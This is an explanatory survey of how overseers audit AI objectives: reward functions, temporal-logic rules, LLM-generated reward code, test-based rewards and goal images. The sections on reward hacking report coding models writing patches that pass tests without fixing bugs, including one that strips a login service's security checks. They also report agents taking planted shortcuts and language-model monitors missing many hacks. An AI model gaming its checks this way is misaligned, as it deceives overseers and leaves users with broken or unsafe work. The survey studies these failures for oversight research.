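In a small study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty task, which is closer to auditing a reward than writing one is. They first saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs, with videos, and then picked the reward that better matched the expert's preferences. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward performed better.

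When participants saw only the rewards and the expert's ranking, they were right 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. One wrote that it is very hard to "just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Taking longer didn't reliably help. Three participants made no mistakes, so some people can do this, at least with four numbers and a small grid. When participants also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking, they were right 93% of the time.

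### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. For nine of these papers, they could calculate the return for a whole trip. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher return. For instance, the reward for progress before the crash can add up to more than the crash penalty.

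They also calculated how much risk is acceptable under each reward function. In the toy example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Five safe trips and one crash add up to zero, so driving scores better than staying parked for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in six, even though the −50 looks severe next to the 10. For a car that crashes once in 100,000 trips, staying parked would score better only if the penalty were at least about a million.

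None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often such teenagers crash. Even under the strictest function, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often would earn more reward on average by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

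These figures describe the reward functions without discounting, but nearly all the papers used discounting in training, so we can't infer from the figures how the trained cars drove. A practical argument for small penalties is that an untrained car facing a huge one may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The reward code would then still specify the real objective.

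Shaping was common here too. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it. One paper, for example, penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight papers explained how their rewards were designed, and all eight described adjusting them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error, and Shi and Knox describe the practice as still common in 2026. A reward tuned this way may produce good driving in the tests, but a reader may still learn very little from it about what the designer wanted.

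### Rules without sums

If adding up rewards causes the trouble, overseers might do better with rules. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for stating what must happen and when, such as "always stay more than one square away from an opponent, and reach the flag within 30 steps". A behaviour either satisfies such a specification or it doesn't, so there are no weights to trade off. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from the previous decade that called these specifications interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

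Siu and colleagues tested this with 62 adults, most of whom had little or no background in formal methods. Each participant saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team's robots. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some permitted plan would lose.

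On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, while guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. They tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed the blue team to lose. In an audit, approving a faulty objective is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one.

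Expertise helped only modestly. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident whether or not they were right, so an overseer's manager couldn't use an expert's confidence to decide which answers to check again. Translating the formulas into English did not significantly affect accuracy, although participants preferred the English versions.

Siu and colleagues suspect that people stop once they find one plan that wins, when they should be looking for one that loses. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to fix this by making people work through examples. Some of their 55 participants had to produce a losing behaviour before rejecting a specification, or three winning ones before approving it. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The groups that produced examples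 were not significantly more accurate than the group that didn't, though they took about twice as long.

One participant took a more promising approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This is a good way to read any objective because it directs attention to the worst behaviour the objective allows. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases or having software find them.

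The sessions were short, the games were artificial, and temporal logic is not reward code. But the participants' mistakes can't have come from forgetting to add up rewards, so replacing a reward function with strict rules would not be enough to make an objective easy to audit. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), people instead label example runs and answer questions in ordinary language, and the software works out the formula. This method has not yet been studied with human users.

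### What an overseer can't see in the code

All the rewards so far used quantities that the reader could take at face value. Reward code for a real car might look more like this:

```python
def reward(camera, gps):
    if crash_detector(camera) > 0.9:
        return -50
    if at_destination(gps):
        return 10
    return -0.1
```

The first condition means "if the detector's output is above 0.9", though most readers will take it to mean "if the car has crashed". If the detector is a neural network, its behaviour depends on perhaps millions of weights that nobody can read, much like the networks behind a task vector. It might miss a scrape against a dark wall, and the car would not be penalised. Training can make such errors more important, because the agent tries many ways of driving and keeps those with a high return, including any whose crashes the detector misses. Sensors cause similar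 problems. If the GPS is off by 20 metres, the car may receive its reward of 10 on the wrong side of the road.

A learned component can also contain the same fault as P23's reward. Engineers often train a reward model on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Marklund and colleagues analyse the case where people choose the clip that leaves the agent in a more promising position, but the training method assumes they are judging only what happened in the clip. They prove that, with single-step clips and enough data, the learned reward measures how promising each state is, so the agent earns reward for means as if they were ends. A reviewer can at least see and question the 0.5 in P23's code, whereas a call to a learned model contains no such number.

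A variable's name can mislead even when the calculation is simple. Shi and Knox suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. If a programmer named this variable `collision_cost`, a reviewer might not notice that it also penalizes emergency braking to avoid a collision. Shi and Knox recommend using several measures if an agent could exploit a single one.

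Other parts of the objective may be in a different file. The code above subtracts 0.1 per step, presumably to encourage the car to hurry. If a crash ends the episode and there is no discounting, a trip of 600 steps returns about −50, the same as crashing immediately. For any longer trip, the best policy is to crash at once. A 600-step trip lasts one minute at ten steps per second and 30 seconds at twenty.

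Adding a discount factor of 0.99 removes the incentive to crash, because the step penalties can then never add up to more than 10. But it also makes an arrival 600 steps away worth only 0.02, so even a slight risk of crashing on the way would make it better not to set off. The same code can therefore reward crashing or staying still, depending on settings outside the function.

*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) examines this kind of mismatch. It gives a case in which the policy with the highest discounted return does not have the highest total reward, and shows that changing the value of the final state can make the two agree. An overseer needs to know the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, but only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely in their review fully described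 all four, and they had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

### Finding the fault

An advantage of reward code is that most of these faults can be traced to a specific place. P23's fault is the reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. The calculation above shows that if this number were below about 0.3, commuting would be worthwhile even at nine steps. A tester can try the crash detector on photographs of crashes without involving the rest of the car. The termination rule and the discount factor are also written down somewhere, and anyone who finds them can redo the calculation. Knox and colleagues found faults in seven reward functions with one comparison and some arithmetic, without training a car, and anyone on the original teams could have done the same.

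But someone has to think of the right comparison. No single line of P23's code is wrong, and the whole function works when the food is nearby. To find the fault, a reviewer has to consider the code together with the most difficult layout. The studies of temporal logic suggest that people who look for a problem often stop once they have found a case that works. Finding the faulty component is not always enough either, because a reviewer may establish that the crash detector is unreliable without being able to say which crashes it will miss next.

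Sometimes the reward code contains no mistake to find. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's two-switch example, the mistake is in the supervisor's beliefs, so a second reviewer would help only if they knew which switch was which.

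## What changes when a language model writes the reward code?

The experts who wrote rewards for Hungry-Thirsty explained their thinking as they worked, so we know that P23 saw the danger in rewarding a hungry agent. Reviewers can likewise ask a colleague why a bonus is 0.5. When a language model writes the code and a search keeps whichever version scores best, reviewers have no colleague to ask, and there may be no reason for the number except that it worked.

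### How the search works

The best-known system of this kind is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). It gives GPT-4 a short description of a task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, measures how well each policy does the task, and keeps the best reward. It then shows GPT-4 that reward, with a summary of how each term's value changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions. After five rounds it returns the best reward found. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, so the winner came from up to 400 candidates. Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

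An overseer of such a system has to check two objectives, the reward code that the agent learns from and the score that determines which code is kept. In Eureka, people wrote the score.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lets a person guide revisions to the reward code. GPT-4 writes a reward from an instruction, and after training the user watches videos of the agent and types corrections. For example, an instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down didn't specify which way up its body should be, and one sentence of feedback resolved the ambiguity. The user never sees the code, which Xie and colleagues consider an advantage because people who can't program can use the method. But it also means that nobody has to read the reward code, even if it is easy to read.

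Ma and colleagues also used written feedback to teach a humanoid to run. The resulting humanoid ran a little slower than one trained on Eureka's original best reward, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it.

### Terms that survive because they score well

Ma and colleagues print a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, with revisions that GPT-4 made during a search. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. A revision fixed this by making the reward fall with distance. Another revision added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, which in simplified form looks like this:

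```python
excess = spin_speed - limit
if excess > 0:
    spin_penalty = exp(-5 * excess)
else:
    spin_penalty = 0
total = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * spin_penalty
```

The penalty wrongly shrinks as the object spins faster above the limit, which a reader who trusted the name `spin_penalty` would miss. Just above the limit, `spin_penalty` is close to 1 and subtracts 0.2 from the reward. At one unit above the limit, it has fallen to 0.007 and subtracts almost nothing, so the hand gets more reward for spinning the object much too fast than slightly too fast.

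If a person had written that line, a reviewer would call it a mistake and ask for a correction. In a search, a term like this may survive because it helps training in some way, or only because it does no harm. A reviewer can't tell which from the score, and neither reason would show that anyone wanted the behaviour.

Comparing the code with a trusted reward is also not enough to judge it. Ma and colleagues found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few correlated negatively while performing much better than them. They see this as evidence that Eureka's search can discover design principles people would find counterintuitive. An overseer who rejected every unfamiliar reward would therefore reject many that work.

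An overseer also can't approve the language model once and then trust every reward it writes. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a grid game where they had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They combined five rewards generated for this task with five random starting points for training. They estimated that differences between the rewards accounted for 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty interval of 66% to 100%.

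The overseer only has to read the winning reward out of the 400 candidates, but a larger search can make that reward more likely to be flawed. Suppose one reward in a hundred leads to behaviour that scores well without doing the task properly. Someone who tries five rewards has about a 5% chance of finding such a reward, while a search through 400 independent candidates has a 98% chance. If that behaviour scores higher than doing the task properly, the search will select the reward that led to it.

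### BIRD: comparing the methods

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced the BIRD benchmark in October 2026. The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and the Anthropic Fellows Program, implemented 14 published methods in one framework and compared six of them, including Eureka. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search ran for five rounds of eight candidates, except in one method that trained only four policies in total.

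The 21 tasks came from four collections. In Meta-World, a robot arm does simple jobs such as pressing a button, and in Assistax, a robot arm cares for a simulated patient. Gym MuJoCo uses simple simulated bodies, and in HumanoidBench, a humanoid walks or crawls. A method called REvolve did best on every collection except HumanoidBench, and the other methods performed about equally well. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as showing the model its earlier attempts, and only four clearly helped.

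Most of the generated rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tuned the coefficients. BIRD suggests this is the likely reason extra rounds added little. These revisions are easy to follow because the code from two rounds will often differ in just a few numbers. But changing a single number can change which policy is best, as in P23's reward, and an overseer couldn't tell from the new coefficients alone whether it had.

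The researchers also measured how far the generated rewards were from each benchmark's own hand-written reward. Their measure ignores shaping, and a distance of 0 means two rewards have the same optimal policies. On Meta-World, the rewards from three of the four methods they measured were about 0.2 from the hand-written reward, while random rewards were 0.65 from it. Revision didn't bring the rewards closer. Between the first and last rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

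How closely a reward matched the hand-written one was also almost unrelated to how well the policies trained on it performed. The researchers measured distance only on states that a competent policy visits, so two rewards could be nearly identical by this measure and still score strange behaviour differently, and strange behaviour is what an auditor most needs to know about.

### Good scores for bad behaviour

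Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated each clip for completion (whether the agent did the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Clips | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
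|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark, because the arm often held a plausible pose and the camera didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. The human ratings may well be less accurate than the benchmark here. On HumanoidBench, the raters were harsher, because the benchmark rewards upright forward movement that they did not regard as walking or crawling.

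This study is small, and both raters worked on the project. HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks, and the uncertainty interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76. On the clips they both saw, the raters agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54).

Even so, the HumanoidBench cases are convincing. The walking reward multiplies a score for upright posture by scores for moving at about 1 metre per second and for using little effort. Nine of the 67 filmed policies earned at least 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two policies. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much. Anyone who read the reward closely could have predicted the hopping, because none of its terms depends on which way the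 robot faces or how it uses its legs.

People wrote that reward by hand, but on HumanoidBench the Eureka-style methods in the comparison used it to choose among the rewards they generated. A fault in the hand-written reward can affect every reward that a search selects, and an overseer who audits only the generated code will not find it.

In Assistax, a policy trained on a generated reward learned to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. It scored well on the benchmark's hand-written reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The hand-written reward includes terms for contact force, so a reviewer who checked for such terms would have been satisfied. The policy may still have scored well because the reward is summed over 1,000 steps, so a brief burst of force barely lowers the total when the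 other steps go well.

### A second model as reviewer

Since people can't review thousands of generated rewards, several systems have a second model do it. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an early example, used GPT-4 both to write rewards for Minecraft and to review them before training. The reviewer, called the Reward Critic, checks that the code is valid, fits the facts of the game, and does what the writer's comments describe. It can send the code back up to three times.

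Such a critic can catch mistakes like a penalty for touching "magma" when the game's name for it is "lava". That code would run without an error, but the penalty would never apply. Adding the critic raised the success rate in a search for diamonds from 35.1% to 40.5%.

The critic did not prevent faults that depended on how the agent would respond. One reward encouraged movement, so the agent collected it by going back and forth. A later version penalised having lava in view, so the agent looked up or down and stopped exploring properly. Another GPT-4 component found both problems by reading records of failed runs. A reviewer could have found both in the code by asking how an agent could collect the reward with the least effort, but the critic's instructions were to compare the code with its stated purpose.

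Simple automatic checks can miss even more problems. In some experiments, BIRD required each reward to give an expert's run a higher score than a random one before any training, and this check rejected none of about 600 candidates. In one round of Eureka that BIRD reports, all eight rewards passed the standard code checks, but the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

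More recent systems therefore have a model review the behaviour as well. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. The model divides the instruction into steps, scores each step from videos of the trained agent and describes what went wrong. In one task, a humanoid had to push a package with its hands but leaned on it with its torso. The benchmark counted this as success. The model detected the weak hand contact and rewrote the code to multiply the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact from both hands. An overseer can read that change and see why it is there, which was not true of the inverted spin penalty.

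On four humanoid tasks, policies from this system averaged 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, whose humanoid threw the package to its destination. But GPT-4.1 gave those scores and GPT-5 had done the reviewing, so the comparison shows that one model gave higher scores to policies produced with another model's corrections.

BIRD gives some reason for caution. On high-scoring policies, its vision-language judge's ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. The search chooses its winner from these policies, so errors on them matter most. The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers discovered only when they looked at the clips.

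A reviewer that objects too often can also make the reward code worse. Wang and colleagues used an automatic warning for agents that earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. It was meant to catch cases like one where a generated reward of 0.02 per forward step taught an agent to walk in circles and succeed only about 5% of the time. But for running tasks with no definition of success, the recorded success rate was always zero, so the warning appeared in every round and the language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. In one grid game, turning the warning off raised average success from 71% to 100%, though with only three training runs for each version.

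### When the reward is a set of tests

Developers often train language models on objectives written as code. In a typical programming exercise, the model receives a bug report and writes a *patch*, a change to the program that should fix the bug. It earns a reward if the patch passes a set of tests. Each test is a small program that a person can read, such as one that checks whether `total([2, 3])` returns 5. A function that always returns 5 would pass this test without adding the numbers. Exploiting such a gap between the reward and the intended task is called *reward hacking*.

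*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests had rewarded wrong answers in data used to train a coding model. The data contained only patches that had passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches and compared them with the correct fixes, and 19.4% behaved differently on a case described in the bug report. A language model reviewed these differences and judged most harmless or unclear, which left 6.9% of the patches as wrong fixes. Other model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the models' judgments.

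The tests rewarded three wrong patches. One made an exception for the exact item the test checked. Another detected the random numbers the test used and looked up the answers in a prepared table. The third removed security checks from a login service, which could do real harm if anyone used the patch.

How faulty a set of tests appears depends on which model is trying to get round it. When Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write wrong patches that would pass, it succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the same tasks. Both models could see part of the correct fix, and without it Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32%. An audit that finds few faults today may therefore be a poor guide to how the same tests will hold up once a more capable model trains on them.

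Careful human work doesn't remove the problem either. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and found 23 that still accepted a wrong patch. In one, the program was supposed to reject unsafe input, but the patch rejected only the two examples in the tests.

Model reviewers did poorly at checking repairs to tests. Rajan had one model write new tests to block known wrong patches, and another judge whether each test would work. For 61 of the tests the judge approved, running the code could show whether they worked, and only 31 did. Of the other 30, 14 rejected the correct fix and 16 let the wrong patch through. Running a test against one right and one wrong answer takes little work and exposes both kinds of error, so there is little reason to rely on a judge where this is possible. However, someone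 overseeing a walking robot seldom has a reference as definite as a correct patch.

### How often monitors notice

Other studies have tested whether a monitor can spot reward hacking from an agent's actions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. According to two language-model judges, agents took a shortcut in between 21% and 76% of runs, depending on the agent. Adding a rule about valid solutions to the instructions lowered the rate from 62% to 38% for GPT-5.4, but only from 79% to 73% for the Claude model that took shortcuts most often. Making the objective clearer to a human reader evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it.

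Estimates of how well monitors detect such behaviour differ. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. They also checked the results against human review. Their programming problems made it easy to cheat by copying the expected answers into the program or editing the test files, and both methods leave clear evidence in the code.

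*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) used a more varied collection of coding runs. The best model in its January 2026 tests, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, detected 63% of the hacks. Detection improved when the model saw a suspicious run alongside more honest ones. Newer models may do better, but a monitor with a 63% detection rate would have missed about 120 of the 324 wrong fixes that Rajan eventually identified among the coding model's 5,016 training examples.

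## What does a goal state tell an overseer, and what does it leave out?

To predict behaviour from reward code, an overseer has to work out which behaviour would earn the most reward. A goal state, such as a photograph of a laid table or the statement "the suitcase is in the office", shows the intended result directly, so an overseer can compare it with what they had in mind without adding up any rewards. People make requests of each other in much the same way, by describing the result they want.

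A goal is broader than the example that represents it. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal as a set of equivalent states of the world, which differ only in ways that don't matter. A photograph of a laid table shows one of these states. Whoever took it would presumably accept the same table in different light, but perhaps not with the forks on the wrong side. An overseer has to find out which other states would count as success. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises many such questions about a mouse that runs towards cheese. The mouse's goal might be that piece or any cheese, and it might be to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later.

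### Facts, poses and images

A *symbolic goal* is a list of facts that must all be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the office" and "the door is closed". Any state where they all hold is acceptable, whatever else is true, so a reader can see exactly what the goal requires. Someone still has to define when each fact is true, for example whether a suitcase sticking halfway out of the office door counts as inside.

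A *goal pose* gives the position of every joint, which fixes the robot's body almost completely, but it contains nothing about the surroundings. For example, a pose with an outstretched arm is the same goal whether or not someone is standing in front of the robot.

A *goal image* includes the surroundings, but only from one viewpoint. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes rearranging objects as a test for robots, points out that anything out of view could be in several places. A picture also can't easily specify that one object should be inside another, since a photograph of a closed drawer doesn't show whether the knives are in it. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) recommends that a picture used to send a robot to an object show it clearly and leave other objects out. A close view of an armchair is a fairly clear request, but a wide shot of the living room could refer to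 the chair, the sofa or the spot where the photographer stood.

### What the end state leaves open

A goal state most obviously leaves out how the agent gets there. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box from one place to another. People expect it not to break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into anyone on the way, but "the box is at B" would be true even if it did all three. A goal image that showed the vase intact would rule out breaking it, but no image of the final scene would rule out bumping into someone who has since left the room.

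Side effects can also be much larger than the task. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith, Muise and Xu, 2022) describes a robot truck whose goal is to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can no longer enter those squares. A route straight through the animals' habitat would still satisfy the goal.

The same problem arises when people give software agents goals in words. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, checked some of its tasks for side effects and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often caused harmful ones while making progress on the task. It concludes that such agents put visible task completion first. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that adds unrequested items to a shopping cart. It argues that graders often can't list such actions in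 advance, and that finding them requires checking the whole run.

A goal also omits speed and force. "The cup is on the table" is true whether the robot sets the cup down gently or drops it from a few centimetres up. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) similarly describes throwing a ball into a basket as one goal shared by many tasks with different conditions and standards of performance. Li and colleagues discarded the velocities from their recordings when they gave poses to the real humanoid robot as goals. The robot still moved smoothly from pose to pose because its training had favoured human-like motion and penalised abrupt actions. An agent trained differently might lunge into the same pose.

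Finally, a goal doesn't specify what should happen after the agent reaches it. A planning program typically stops when the listed facts are true, but Li and colleagues' robot kept pursuing its goal, a T-pose. It took a step back when someone pushed it, and after someone pulled it to the ground, it stood up and spread its arms again. Li and colleagues rightly present this as robustness, but someone who had pushed the robot aside to get past would welcome it less. The overseer would see the same picture of a T-pose in either case.

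### Can people write and read goals?

Rani and colleagues compared symbolic goals with reward functions in a study of 30 people, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Half wrote objectives and half predicted behaviour, and everyone worked with both forms. The study used three small worlds: a robot carrying a suitcase around a workspace, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that takes a passenger to a destination and has to keep its battery charged.

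Each world had six or seven facts and four or five actions. One group of participants watched a video of a behaviour, then wrote an objective to produce it. To write a goal, they chose the facts that should be true at the end. To write a reward function, they filled in a grid with a score for each combination of a fact and an action, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. The other group saw an objective and picked the matching behaviour from three videos.

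| Task | Participants | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | 15 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Writing an objective, main study | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Writing, with videos that show facts becoming false | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Writing, suitcase world only, rewards for facts without actions | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The difference in prediction is one answer out of 45. Participants also took about as long with goals (83 seconds) as with rewards (91 seconds). Even so, 87% found goals easier to predict from.

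In the writing task, surprisingly, only 8 of 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of 45 reward functions. The most common mistake was to include *intermediate facts*, which become true during the task but are false by the end. For example, a participant who had watched the robot move a suitcase might list both "the robot is holding the suitcase" and the suitcase's final location. This describes a procedure, but a planner requires all the facts in a goal to be true at once, and these two can't be. A reward function can include both steps, because the agent can collect points for picking up the suitcase and more points later for putting it down.

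The two follow-up studies partly support this explanation. In one, the videos showed which facts had become false, and most participants wrote correct goals, but only five people took part. In the other, participants scored facts alone instead of combinations of facts and actions, and did equally well with both forms. Rani and colleagues infer that including actions had helped people write rewards in the main study.

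Participants strongly preferred writing goals, despite the mistakes they made in them. In the main study, they took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 to write a reward function, and 87% found goals easier to specify. They also rated their own performance higher with goals (14.2 out of 20) than with rewards (10.2). An overseer who relied on these participants' judgment to choose which objectives to double-check would have chosen the wrong ones.

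Rani and colleagues expected participants to leave facts out, but they more often included too many. Six of the eight correct goals contained unnecessary facts. This may not carry over to real rooms, because participants chose from a list of facts, so the study didn't test whether they would think of something unlisted, such as a vase.

The high prediction scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Random guessing among three videos would be right a third of the time. Every objective in that task was correct, so the study didn't test whether people would notice a faulty one. The worlds were also deterministic, and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops like the endless drinking in Hungry-Thirsty, so rewards might do worse relative to goals in a more realistic world. Rani and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

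### Behaviour that no goal can produce

Some behaviours can't result from a goal state, however carefully someone writes it. Suppose a guard robot should walk from room A through B and C to D, but a door leads straight from A to D. An optimal planner takes the shortest plan, so the robot will use the door if the goal is true in D but not in A, and do nothing if the goal is already true in A. No goal about the final state therefore produces the patrol.

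Rani and colleagues prove that there are such behaviours, and that a reward function exists for each one as long as the behaviour never visits the same state twice. Their proof uses a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal, including the patrol. This is a rather weak sense of "producing" a behaviour, because an agent with that reward could equally well do nothing. But if a reward function can score every action in every state separately, it can make the patrol the only optimal behaviour by giving 0 for each step of the patrol and for stopping in D, and −1 for anything else. Alternatively, one could keep the goal and add facts like "the robot has visited B", provided the system records them.

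Rani and colleagues give a formula for turning any goal into a reward function. The agent earns one unit for each goal fact that is true when it ends the task, and discounting encourages it to finish quickly. This means the agent also earns something for a half-finished job. If one of two facts is already true and making the other true takes 35 steps, stopping at once earns one unit. Finishing earns two units, but at a discount factor of 0.98 they are worth only 0.99 now, so the agent would stop immediately. Rewarding the agent only when all the facts are true avoids this, but an overseer who had read just the goal wouldn't know which version the agent was using.

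Reward functions have limits too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that there are tasks no *Markov* reward (one that depends only on the current situation, not on the history) can express. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find the same for most tasks that combine several objectives or require a particular attitude to risk.

### Which differences count in a picture

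An agent given a goal image needs a way to measure how close it is to the goal. *LeWorldModel*, a 2026 system, uses a neural network called an *encoder* to turn each image into a list of 192 numbers. It predicts the lists that would result from various sequences of actions, then chooses the sequence whose final list is closest to the goal's. The encoder therefore determines which differences between images affect the agent's choice of actions. B has the same role in a forward-backward agent, where z = B(goal).

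An encoder's output can contain a piece of information that has almost no effect on the measured distance to the goal. Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, ten times the room's brightness and a tenth of the cup's position in centimetres. Multiplying the second number by ten recovers the cup's position exactly. But a cup 10 centimetres out of place adds only 1 to the squared distance from the goal, while a one-unit change in brightness adds 100. The agent therefore treats pictures with the cup in different places as nearly the same goal, but pictures of the same scene in different light as very different goals.

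In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in real encoders. For pairs of images, they compared the distance between the encodings with the difference in task-relevant properties, such as an object's position. The table shows how well the two correlated. DINO-WM, the second system, uses an encoder already trained on a large collection of ordinary images.

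| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block into place) | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Reacher (move a jointed arm to a target) | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Two-Room (travel between two rooms) | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze (travel through a maze) | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Hu and colleagues could still recover most of the relevant information from LeWorldModel's encodings, so a test that only checked whether the encoder captured the block's position would have been misleading.

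*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the 0.13 correlation for Push-T but interprets it differently. The distance between encodings grows quickly as the block moves away from its target, then levels off, so the encoder barely distinguishes a large error from a very large one. Among the closest 5% of pairs, the correlation was 0.41, which suggests that the encoder is more useful near the goal. The paper also reports that moving the block one pixel changed the encoding about three times as much as moving the agent the same distance. If someone used a goal picture to show where the agent should end up, the planner would give the agent's position less weight than the block's.

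Errors of this kind can decide whether the agent succeeds. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which LeWorldModel's encoder rated a cube 10 centimetres from its target as closer to the goal than one 1.5 centimetres away. The encoder put physically different states in the wrong order in 45.5% of the paper's comparisons for the cube task. In another case, changing only the appearance of the scene led the agent to choose a plan that failed. When the researchers restored the original appearance for the first planning step, the agent succeeded.

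Background changes also hurt other encoders. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) found that different backgrounds lowered DINO-WM's success rate in a maze by 10% to 40%. In a version of Push-T with little training data, moving coloured dots lowered it by 75%. The largest source of variation in the encodings they examined was mostly background and layout. *CF-JEPA* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel failed on every task it tried with two visual distractors. Bhosikar and colleagues showed that a change to the goal image too small for people to see could lower success on Push-T from 87% to 32%, so even careful inspection of the image may not reveal what the agent is pursuing.

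These tests took place in simulation, but Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, found a similar weakness in a real robot. The robot had to move one object near another on a countertop, given either a photograph or a hand-drawn sketch of the goal. After setting up the scene, the researchers added five to nine other objects. With a photograph, the robot often picked up and put down the wrong object, and it retried excessively in 67% of runs, compared with 13% with a sketch. The objects ended up an average of 7.95 pixels from their targets with photographs and 4.78 with sketches.

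Sundaresan and colleagues blame the retrying on too much attention to pixel-level details, which sometimes led the robot to knock things off the table. A sketch contains only what someone chose to draw, so an overseer can see what that person thought was important. But sketches also have gaps. When asked to stand a can upright, the robot tended to put it in the right place but leave it lying down.

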